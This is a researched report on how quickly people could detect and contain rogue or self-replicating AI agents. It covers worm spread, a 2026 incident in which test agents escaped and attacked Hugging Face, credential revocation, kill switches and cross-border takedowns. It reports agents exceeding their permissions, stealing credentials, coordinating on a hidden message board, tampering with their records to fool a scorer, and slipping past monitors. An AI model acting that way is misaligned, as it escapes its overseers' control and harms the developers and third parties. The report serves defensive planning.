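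Both older worms tried internet addresses at random. This produces logistic growth, which is exponential at first and levels off as more attempts hit machines that are already infected or immune. Slammer slowed down before it ran out of targets because, after about three minutes, its copies were making a combined 55 million attempts a second and parts of the internet could not carry the traffic.

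Slammer spread faster than Code Red because it did not wait for replies. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains that Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer before sending its code. Slammer fitted the whole attack, including its own code, into a single 404-byte packet. An infected machine could send these packets as fast as its connection allowed, and any vulnerable machine that received one began running a new copy.

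The published figures roughly account for the difference in speed. With about 4.3 billion possible internet addresses and 75,000 vulnerable machines, about one address in 57,000 led to a target. Each copy of Slammer made around 4,000 attempts a second on average, so it would have hit a target about every 14 seconds. If each new copy did the same, the number of copies would double about every ten seconds, close to the measured 8.5. A slide presentation, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, puts Code Red at only about six attempts a second. At that speed, a copy needed about half an hour to hit a target, although its targets were almost five times as common.

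A model of many gigabytes cannot spread this way. Moving a 54 GB file at 1 Gbit/s takes seven minutes, during which the same connection could carry about 134 million Slammer packets. An AI copy also needs a GPU, and someone or something has to install and start the model, whereas Slammer needed only an ordinary computer with the vulnerable software and started running as soon as it arrived.

Many sites began blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues consider a quick response, but by then the worm had reached almost every vulnerable machine. They conclude that blocking by people did nothing to limit the number of infections, and that defences against such worms have to be automatic. Slammer was also easy to block, because its traffic was simple to recognise and most sites could block it without disrupting anything important.

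Internet-wide worms later became less common. Rohlf gives several reasons, including faster patching, better detection and more varied software. Attackers also came to prefer stealth, and they could use a valuable flaw more profitably for spying or crime than in an easily noticed worm.

An AI-driven worm would weaken two of these protections, variety and patching, since it can look for a different way into each machine. Guan and colleagues tested this with flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The agent, which could read the published advisories, took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. In 2024, Rohlf thought autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no model could break into systems well enough. After the 2026 tests, that part of his argument no longer holds, at least for weakly defended machines, but he is still right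 that an AI has to earn, buy or seize its computing power.

### Amodei's botnet forecast

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that AI companies should slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026). He worried that within six to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. A botnet is a network of machines that an attacker controls without their owners' permission. Amodei had in mind a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face but more capable, and said it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

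*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports reactions from security specialists. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible and expensive, because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security firm, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such forecasts leave out the steps from concept to reality. Sabin adds that Amodei gave few specifics and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were in a hacking test with their safety classifiers switched off.

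Others found a narrower version of the warning credible. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already cause billions of dollars in damage and would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. In 2024, according to Gulf News, a single faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. That incident shows how much damage one supplier's software can do, but it did not involve self-replication.

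Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised the objection most relevant to speed. He told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has infected its machines, while an AI swarm needs models and computing power. Companies can cut off access to commercial models, and attackers who use open models still have to pay for computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". His objection only partly applies to the Toronto worm, which was designed to run its model on the GPUs of machines it had broken into, at no cost to the attacker, though it would still need to find enough GPUs.

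Each Toronto run had the equivalent of two GPUs and took over about 3.3 machines a day. At the same rate per GPU, breaking into a million similar machines in a month would take roughly 20,000 GPUs. It would take fewer with a faster model and more if the machines were better defended. Keeping control of the machines afterwards could take much less computing power, because ordinary software can do it without calling a model.

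Thickstun's objection about scarce hardware would matter less if the AI didn't have to copy itself to every machine in the botnet. Sabin reports that researchers at the company Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could take over people's accounts on WeChat, a messaging service, and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking anything. A rogue AI that produced a small program of that kind could stay on a few servers while the program spread at the pace of an ordinary worm. This is a more plausible route to a large botnet than copying a model millions of times. But if the program had a fixed method of attack, patching the flaw it relied on would stop its spread unless the AI supplied a replacement.

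## How long did people take to respond in the 2026 incidents?

In the best-documented incident of 2026, OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice that its agents had got back onto the internet, and another five and a half hours to begin to stop them. Meanwhile, the agents broke into Hugging Face, whose staff cut them off within two and a half days. At both companies, most of that time passed before anyone realised an attack was under way. OpenAI had seen warning signs in May and June but let its tests continue.

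The times below are in UTC and come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked on OpenAI's premises to study the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their remit did not include OpenAI's response, so the response times rest largely on the two companies' own accounts.

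The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without its usual safety filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat by agents that had inferred the company might host the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked.

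### The warnings in May and June

OpenAI gave the agents no direct internet access but let them download software through an internal package server. In May, during earlier training runs, agents began leaving notes for one another on that server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access at about that time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this as one of several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

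The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's responders that something was probing the company's research network. They traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. Although the responders had largely identified the problem, the on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop.

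OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so activity that would look alarming elsewhere may have looked like part of the test. But the agents had already gained administrator rights on the package server the evening before the alert, and on 29 June they began running their own commands on it. The server stayed in use for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded it late on 4 July.

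Responders discovered the intrusion through the outage, not the earlier alert. While restoring the server on 5 July, they noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50. They found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. Agents that sent less traffic might have kept their access for longer.

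### The restart

Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used and removed the shared credential from new tests. It also reported the flaw to the server software's maker and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Three early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt server failed, so the repair blocked the original method. Agents got through by another route at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online and at most about a day after the tests resumed.

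Judged by the six stages of a response, OpenAI had carried out its decision quickly but had checked too little. Staff had found the flaw and the stolen access. Responders had also identified the message board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the managers responsible for incident response still did not know it existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. The company had a good description of the problem eight days before its managers needed it, but it did not reach them.

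Cleaning the server also left the models unchanged. OpenAI had trained its main research model while agents could still use the message board and reach the internet, and agents running that model built a new board on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents had joined it within a few hours of its first message. Revoking a credential removes one means of access, but an agent that has learned to look for such access can start looking again.

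### Hugging Face's weekend

Agents found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials on the public internet on 10 July and shared them on their message board. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, they made one of Hugging Face's production servers disclose internal data, including credentials for the company's own systems. Those credentials were on the board 26 minutes later. To stop the agents from sharing them, someone at Hugging Face would have had to notice the disclosure and cut off the agents within those 26 minutes.

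The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 that afternoon. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several clusters. They ran code on 41 servers, by OpenAI's count. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, two-thirds of them from the Saturday and Sunday. The last action was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut network access.

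The attack therefore lasted at most 57 hours 36 minutes after the first disclosure of internal data. Hugging Face's timeline covers four and a half days because it starts on 9 July and includes the steps the agents took before they reached the company's internal systems.

Most of the 57 hours probably passed before Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday, its staff missed the attack over the weekend, then discovered it and cut off the agents within about 14 hours. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

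Hugging Face already had an AI reading its security logs, and credits it with flagging the attack. According to noze's summary, the delay arose earlier, when the system failed to raise the severity of signals from several security tools and nobody combined those signals during the attack. A tool that reads every log can speed up detection only if its warning reaches someone who will act on it.

People may also have done less to end the attack than the dates suggest. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators they had identified, stopped running early on 12 July. They do not know why. The attack had therefore weakened considerably a day before Hugging Face cut the connection, although the remaining agents were still downloading its source code early on 13 July. If the coordinators had kept running, the attack might have done more damage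 in the time people took to respond.

### Hosted AI models refused to help

After finding the attack, Hugging Face needed to work out what the agents had done, especially which credentials they had taken. It first sent the attack logs to AI models hosted by other companies, but those models blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the models' safety rules could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

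The company then used its own machines to run GLM-5.2, the same open-weight model that later completed the copying cycle in Anthropic's household-device test. Hugging Face says the model helped it do in hours what would usually take days. The company made no controlled comparison, but its estimate is plausible. At one minute per action, reading 17,600 actions would take 293 hours, or nearly four working days for a team of ten. Running the model locally also kept the logs, and the stolen credentials in them, on the company's systems.

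The analysis mattered for containment because a company can selectively revoke only the credentials it knows were stolen. The agents had encoded much of the material they took. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the logs with the agents' own key. Revoking only the secrets found by the simple search would have left most of the stolen ones valid. A company can instead replace every credential, including those the attackers never saw, and Hugging Face began a broader replacement of this kind as a precaution.

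Hugging Face does not say how much the refusals delayed its response. Its agents analysed the complete log of the attack, which suggests that they did much of this work after the connection had been cut. The refusals may therefore have delayed the clean-up more than the containment. In an attack that was still spreading, they could have delayed both. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one, though it says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Smaller companies may lack the GPUs to follow that advice.

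Fast analysis can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues had six days to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts and gave much of the work to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". The agents under investigation had tampered with parts of their own records in at least 96 of the transcripts, and an automated search missed some clear cases. The tampering was small in scale and meant to deceive the test's scorer, but a responder who asks an AI to list everything an attacker did should still expect gaps.

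### Four days to connect two investigations

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by AI agents but could not identify the model that had driven them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack and were still active in its research systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the first contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. On either date, the companies first spoke at least three days before they discovered they were investigating the same event.

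The discovery came on 20 July, as a by-product of another investigation. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and that in its own investigation it had come across the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside account where the agents kept their files.

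This delay occurred in the identifying stage, which mostly requires thinking. Both companies had enough reasoning ability, but each needed records that the other held. The connection was obvious once they compared them. An adviser working for OpenAI alone could have suggested the comparison on 17 July, but could not have looked up the server's name in Hugging Face's records.

### From the alert to the last shutdown

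OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July (5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where the company is based), after a monitoring tool recorded unusual requests for access. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours 34 minutes later. OpenAI's introduction dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but its table of events includes this earlier step.

The agents kept gaining access during the interval. At 14:43 they were reading stored secrets, 956 in all, including credentials for the monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent completed a task it had been assigned. At the Palisade chain's rate of 54 minutes per hop, 5 hours 34 minutes would be enough for six hops.

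In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The account an agent created at 16:48 lasted until 00:55, about eight hours later. Later that day OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all and cut the research systems' outside connections.

Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the main model's family and locked down its weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which staff had missed because it was handling little traffic.

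These last steps should not count as emergency delays, since the active runs had already stopped and OpenAI was acting as a precaution. But even though OpenAI controlled the systems the models ran on, it found another running version six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down. Checking would probably take longer after a real escape, when copies could be on other companies' machines.

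### Where the time went

The table lists each interval under the stage that seems to account for most of it. Where a company gives only a date, the table shows the interval in whole days.

| From | To | Length | Main stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access, about 26 May | First security alert, 27 June | About 32 days | Noticing: the observation prompted no recorded response |
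| Alert, 27 June | Package server taken offline, 5 July | 8 days | Deciding |
| Incident opened, 5 July 19:50 | Rebuilt server running, 6 July 01:16 | 5 h 26 min | Carrying out |
| Rebuilt server running, 6 July 01:16 | Agents back on the internet, 8 July 00:06 | 46 h 50 min | Checking: staff missed another route |
| Agents back on the internet, 8 July 00:06 | OpenAI's next alert, 19 July 12:03 | 11 days 12 h | Noticing |
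| Hugging Face data exposed, 11 July 04:38 | Last recorded action there, 13 July 14:14 | 57 h 36 min | Mostly noticing |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | Companies make the connection, 20 July | 4 days | Identifying |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July 12:03 | Staff begin stopping runs, 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Identifying, deciding and authorising |
| Runs begin to stop, 19 July | Model family reported shut down, 23 July | 4 days | Carrying out |
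| Model family reported shut down, 23 July | Missed checkpoint shut down, 29 July | 6 days | Checking |

The intervals overlap, so they cannot be added up. OpenAI began stopping the runs 281.5 hours after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July, and 98% of that time passed before the alert. An adviser that answered every question instantly on 19 July would have shortened the response by at most 2%.

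The response time can also be counted from 27 June, by which time OpenAI had its alert and responders had a fairly accurate account of what the agents were doing. The company lost the next eight days because it judged that the test could continue, and ExploitGym kept running until 19 July, apart from a short break early that month. OpenAI misjudged evidence it already had, and good advice could have helped most at this point. Stopping the run might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents later used a different flaw in a new set of tests, but it would at least have given OpenAI a reason to study the message board before restarting.

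OpenAI says that its new monitoring, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, when it knew what to look for. The claim also assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, although they failed to act on one on 27 June.

### Delays elsewhere

Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July covered breaches of three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. The table compares those dates with the delays at OpenAI and Hugging Face, and with Mandiant's median of ten days to detect an intrusion, which Air and colleagues cite.

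| Case | What the interval covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | First exposure of internal data to last recorded action | 2.4 days |
| OpenAI | Agents' return to the internet to the next alert | 11.5 days |
| Anthropic | Earliest tests involved to public disclosure | 3 to 4 months |
| Mandiant's median | Start of an intrusion to its detection | 10 days |

The Anthropic figure runs until the public announcement of the breach, so it may be much longer than the detection time. The other three can be compared more fairly. OpenAI took about as long as a typical victim of human attackers, although the intruders were its own agents, running on systems it controlled. Hugging Face was roughly four times faster than the median, even if the whole interval counts as detection. Transformer found that every incident it reviewed went undetected for at least several days, which suggests that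 OpenAI's delay was closer than Hugging Face's to the norm among AI developers.

A ten-day median would be a problem even against an attacker working at human speed. The agents at Hugging Face went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. An organisation that took ten days to detect them would have discovered the attack long after it had finished.

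### Did any agent copy itself?

Nothing in these accounts amounts to self-replication. OpenAI lists what the agents took from Hugging Face, including credentials, private test data and four collections of source code. It does not report that any agent copied model weights out of its own systems, but it does not explicitly rule this out. An explicit statement would be useful because the agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems by 19 July.

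The "self-respawning fleet" that noze mentions on eleven of Hugging Face's machines appears to have been a set of small control programs that restarted themselves and carried out instructions from agents elsewhere. The models that produced the instructions ran on systems that OpenAI controlled. The programs were not copies of the agents, because the agents had placed something like part of a harness on Hugging Face's machines, but no model.

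About 1,200 agents joined the message board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI had launched all of them. More joined on 10 and 11 July because the company started new batches of tests and because agents that were already running discovered the board. The board's growth shows how quickly agents can recruit one another, not how quickly they can make working copies of themselves.

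The delays in noticing could easily recur in a real escape, since they happened because nobody escalated the alerts and the evidence was split between companies. Stopping an escaped agent would be harder than it was in these incidents. After Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, they kept operating inside OpenAI for another six days, until OpenAI stopped the runs, which it could do because it controlled the systems the models ran on. If one agent had been running its own weights on a rented machine, the shutdown order sent at 17:37 on 19 July would not have stopped it, and OpenAI would have had to find the machine and ask its owner to act.

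## How fast can credentials and cloud accounts be cut off?

Once someone disables a credential, cloud providers usually stop accepting it within seconds or minutes, although one common type of Google key kept working for up to 23 minutes in 2026 tests. Owners often take months or years to disable a leaked credential when they see no sign of an attack. Disabling a credential can stop an agent that depends on a hosted model, but a copy that holds its own weights keeps running until someone stops its machine.

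### The steps of a revocation

Suppose an agent has stolen the key that a shop's website uses to reach its customer database. The shop's staff have to do six things:

1. Find out which key the agent has and which account it belongs to.
2. Identify what depends on the key. The website uses it, but so might a nightly backup that someone set up years ago.
3. Disable the key.
4. End any sessions that are already open, because an agent that has logged in may not need the key again for hours.
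5. Issue a replacement and install it wherever the old key was in use.
6. Check that the website works and that the agent has not given itself another way in.

Google Cloud tells customers to install the new key before disabling the old one, so that nothing breaks. The agent keeps its access until staff disable the old one. If they do that first, the agent loses access sooner, but the website stops working until the new key is in place.

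As a final check, Google Cloud tells customers to search their logs for keys and accounts created during the incident. OpenAI needed this check in July, when an administrator account that an agent had created stayed active for more than seven hours after the first shutdowns.

An engineer may also lack the permissions for some of these steps. On Google Cloud, she can replace a key if she has the right role in one project, but she needs an organisation-wide role to block the account's open sessions without disabling the account. A junior employee on the night shift is unlikely to have that role.

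### Keys, tokens and signing keys

A long-lived key works like a password and stays valid until someone disables it. A short-lived token gives access until it expires by itself, usually after an hour. Programs use a signing key to sign their requests for tokens, so someone who steals the key can keep requesting new tokens until the owner disables it. Google Cloud uses signing keys for its service accounts, which are accounts for programs instead of people.

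Disabling a signing key does not cancel the tokens a program has already obtained with it. Google's service-account tokens last up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer has extended the limit, and nobody can revoke them individually. To cut them off early, the customer has to block or disable the service account, which also affects every legitimate program that uses it. Google advises waiting at least an hour before turning the account back on, because any stolen token that had not yet expired would start working again.

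Temporary credentials from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, last one hour by default and up to 12 hours. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that nobody can revoke them, but AWS checks their permissions at each use, so a customer can make them useless by denying those permissions. The procedure in *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* blocks every session that began before the customer clicked the revoke button or within about 30 seconds afterwards, which allows time for the change to reach all of AWS's systems. It blocks everyone who shares the role, and some of them may lose unsaved work.

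Microsoft also issues tokens that last an hour by default. In applications that support continuous access evaluation, tokens can last up to 28 hours, but Microsoft notifies the application when an administrator disables the account. Microsoft aims for the cutoff to be almost immediate, but it can take up to 15 minutes. Changes to access policies or group membership can take up to a day. The system doesn't cover guest accounts or some applications. Without it, Microsoft says, a deleted user may keep access for up to an hour. *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that an August 2026 post in Microsoft's technical community described instant revocation for service principals, the non-human accounts that software agents use.

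### How long a deleted key keeps working

In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) of the security firm Aikido deleted ten keys over two days and kept sending three to five requests a second with each one. The keys worked for another 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another, because deletions reach some of Google's servers later than others.

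| Credential | Lifetime if nobody intervenes | Delay after someone disables or blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Google API key | Until disabled | 8 to 23 minutes (measured) |
| Newer key for Google's Gemini models | Until disabled | About 1 minute (measured) |
| Google service-account key | Until disabled | About 5 seconds (measured), but existing tokens can last 1 to 12 hours |
| AWS access key | Until disabled | About 4 seconds (measured) |
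| AWS temporary credentials | 1 to 12 hours | About 30 seconds (AWS's allowance) |
| Microsoft token | 1 hour, or up to 28 with continuous evaluation | Up to 15 minutes with continuous evaluation |

Leon warns that deleted Google API keys could keep working for longer than the maximum he measured, since an attacker could send requests faster than he did. A key's owner cannot confirm when it has stopped working, so Leon recommends treating each deletion as a 30-minute operation. Google first declined to change the system, then reopened his report on 22 May as a top-priority bug.

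Even a few seconds can matter against an automated attacker. Leon cites Eduard Agavriloae, who found that a deleted AWS key could still create new credentials in the four seconds before it stopped working. A check made at the moment of deletion could miss these credentials, so responders have to check after the delay has passed.

### How long leaked credentials stay valid

These technical delays are tiny compared with the time owners take to act on a leak. The security company GitGuardian found about 28.6 million new credentials in public code on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, it also retested credentials that had worked when it first found them. Of those from 2022, 64% still worked four years later. The figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 were 66%, 70% and 77%.

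Owners had revoked 23% of the 2025 credentials within about a year, but only 36% of the 2022 credentials after four years. These are different sets of credentials, but the comparison suggests that owners who don't act in the first year seldom act later.

Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches gives a much better figure, also widely quoted, of a median of 94 days to deal with secrets leaked on GitHub, according to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). That median comes from only 141 cases and probably covers only leaks that somebody eventually fixed, while GitGuardian also counts leaks that nobody has fixed.

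*Keys on Doormats* (2026) found that credentials left on public websites stayed there for 12 months on average, and in one case for 60. Only 10% disappeared in the first month. The study measured how long the credentials stayed visible, so some owners may have revoked a key without removing it from the page.

Google reported in early 2023 that project owners took no corrective action in 42% of leaked-key incidents after it tried to contact them (Google Cloud, *Want your cloud to be more secure?*). Specialist organisations can also miss leaks. A contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, left dozens of the agency's internal credentials on GitHub for almost six months before a journalist told the agency (KrebsOnSecurity, *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak*, 2026).

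According to GitGuardian (2026), old credentials most often stay valid because security teams lack the rules and oversight to handle leaks in a workable, repeatable way. GitGuardian also says that teams leave keys alone because replacing one could break a working service. For about 46% of critical secrets, the issuer offers no way to test whether they still work, so a team may not know which leaks are urgent.

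GitGuardian sells tools for this problem and benefits from alarming figures, but the other sources also describe slow responses. None of them measured responses in an emergency, when owners would presumably act faster. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials within hours of opening its incident on 5 July. The figures are more useful for estimating how many working credentials a rogue AI could find without breaking into anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found 14 on the public internet.

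### What providers do automatically

Cloud providers sometimes disable a leaked credential before its owner does. Since June 2024, Google has by default disabled any service-account key it finds in public code, according to *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys* (Liu and Martucci, 2024). Customers can opt out, because the change might interrupt their services.

When AWS finds an exposed key, it blocks some actions that could create new resources or expose data, but leaves the key working for other purposes. It then opens a support case and asks the owner to fully disable the key. The partial block could stop a self-copying AI from starting new machines while keeping the owner's website online. But AWS and Google apply these measures to keys that have appeared in public, so a key that an agent stole from a private network might not trigger them.

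Suspending a whole account is more drastic. Google Cloud suspends accounts or projects over terms violations, missed payments and suspected fraud. It looks for abuse such as leaked credentials, cryptocurrency mining, malware and phishing. A suspension shuts down the machines in the project. Google normally sends a warning first, but can skip it in a security emergency. A fraud check could shut down all the machines an AI was running on a stolen account, even if nobody realised an AI was using them.

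### A mistaken suspension

On 19 May 2026, Google's automated systems wrongly suspended the main account of Railway, a company that runs software for other businesses and has 3 million users. According to the timeline in *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Railway's staff received the first alert at 22:10 UTC and identified the suspension at 22:19. They filed an urgent request with Google at 22:22 and regained access to the account at 22:29.

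Restoring the services took until about 06:14 the next morning because storage, machines and networking each had to recover separately. Railway dates the suspension to 22:20, which is inconsistent with its own first alert ten minutes earlier. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that Google had given no public explanation.

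Railway's machines at AWS and in its own data centres kept running, but customers eventually lost access to them because the system that directed traffic to them was at Google. A rogue AI's copies at other providers would also survive a suspension at Google, and they might not need to be reachable.

Railway got its account back within minutes partly because it could call its account manager at Google. Other customers have to submit an appeal explaining what went wrong, what they have done about it and whether it was deliberate. Google has promised on its support pages to reply within two business days, but ErikaB (2026), in *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process*, acknowledged on behalf of Google's customer forum that the wait can be up to three weeks. Customers who send a second appeal can lose their place in the queue. If a provider suspended accounts more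 readily during an escape, it would shut down some innocent businesses, and with appeals this slow, some of them could stay offline for weeks.

### What each measure stops

The effect of cutting off access depends on where the model runs. The table assumes that the agent has no spare credentials.

| Measure | Agent that calls a hosted model | Copy with its own weights on a rented machine | Copy with its own weights on a hijacked machine |
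|---|---|---|---|
| Developer blocks the account that calls the model | Stops | No effect | No effect |
| Owner revokes other stolen credentials | Keeps running, but loses the systems they opened | Keeps running, but cannot use them to start more machines | Keeps running, but cannot use them to reach other systems |
| Provider suspends the cloud account | Stops if its harness runs there | Stops | Stops if the machine belongs to that account |
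| Someone switches the machine off | Stops if its harness runs there | Stops | Stops |

Google instructs customers to revoke a leaked service-account credential and then, as a separate step, delete any machines that an intruder started with it. The second step is needed because a machine that is already running doesn't need the stolen credential to keep running.

Revoking access can slow an AI's spread even when it doesn't stop the existing copies. If an AI has been renting machines through one stolen account, losing access to that account prevents it from renting more there. The existing copies could still use any data they had downloaded and try to break into other machines.

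### Kill switches for agents

Some companies now sell or build tools that combine several of these measures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That could be true of an agent that depends on credentials and systems the product controls, but a copy running its own weights on someone else's machine would not need them.

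After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began requiring staff to pause any activity flagged by its new monitoring unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 19 July, OpenAI took 5 hours 34 minutes from the alert to the first shutdown. The new rule could save most of that time, because staff who are unsure now have to pause the agents while they investigate. OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to happen without any human decision.

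A kill switch is useful only if someone or something notices the problem. Anthropic tested its own monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, the monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Axios also reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips in 2024 that would not run without a valid licence. In principle, such chips could stop a copy of a rogue AI on a machine whose owner did not cooperate, but the existing technology would have to be made harder to tamper with, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate.

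### One key and 500 keys

A single incident can involve many credentials. GitGuardian analysed the machines compromised in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack and found that 44% held more than ten secrets and 5% held more than 100.

The example below compares one stolen key with 500 keys spread evenly across 20 organisations. All the inputs are assumptions except the provider's delay, which is Leon's median for Google API keys. One coordinator contacts the organisations one at a time. Each organisation has five available engineers, who divide its 25 keys between them. All 20 organisations cooperate without waiting for a legal order.

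| Step | Assumed time | One key | 500 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator contacts the organisations | 15 min each | 15 min | 5 h |
| Organisation finds someone with authority, who approves the revocation | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| Engineers identify what depends on each key | 25 min per key | 25 min | 2 h 5 min |
| Engineers replace each key, disable the old one and check | 15 min per key | 15 min | 1 h 15 min |
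| Provider stops accepting the key | 16 min (measured) | 16 min | 16 min |
| **Time until the last key stops working** | | **2 h 11 min** | **9 h 36 min** |

The total for 500 keys is the time until the last organisation on the coordinator's list finishes. The engineers' work grows from 40 minutes to 333 hours, but the response takes only about four times as long because 100 people share the work. If each organisation had only one engineer, the total would be almost 23 hours. The provider's delay is always 16 minutes because the provider can process all the deletions at once.

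An adviser that instantly identified what depended on each key would save 25 minutes in the first case and just over two hours in the second, if it could read every organisation's records. Having 20 people make the calls at the same time would save 4 hours 45 minutes.

The organisations could also disable all their keys first and repair the damage afterwards. If each had a tested script that took five minutes to run, the last key would stop working after 6 hours 21 minutes, but some services would be down until engineers had installed replacement keys. Google calls a similar mass revocation of users' access disruptive, and advises companies that might need one to write the script in advance and test it on a few users. AWS's *Revoke user access* also recommends automating the work.

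Both totals assume that the coordinator already has a complete list of the stolen keys and that every organisation answers the phone. If one organisation did not reply until the next day, its 25 keys would keep working until then, however quickly the other 19 acted.

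## How long does it take to get providers in several countries to act?

A provider can switch off a customer's machine within minutes once it decides to. A court in the provider's own country can order it to act within days, but a formal request from one state to another usually takes months. Some cross-border orders for evidence take only hours or days, but they only provide data about a machine and don't shut it down. Volunteers fighting the Conficker worm in 2009 needed almost three weeks to bring in organisations from more than 100 countries, and millions of computers were still infected months later.

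### Three routes to a foreign provider

The engineer in the invented case has found her company's model running on a machine rented from a foreign hosting company. Her quickest option is to persuade the host that its customer has broken the terms of service. Such terms usually let a provider suspend an account on its own judgement, as Google's systems did with Railway's. But the host has no obligation to her, and it may have to compensate the customer if it suspends the account and she is wrong.

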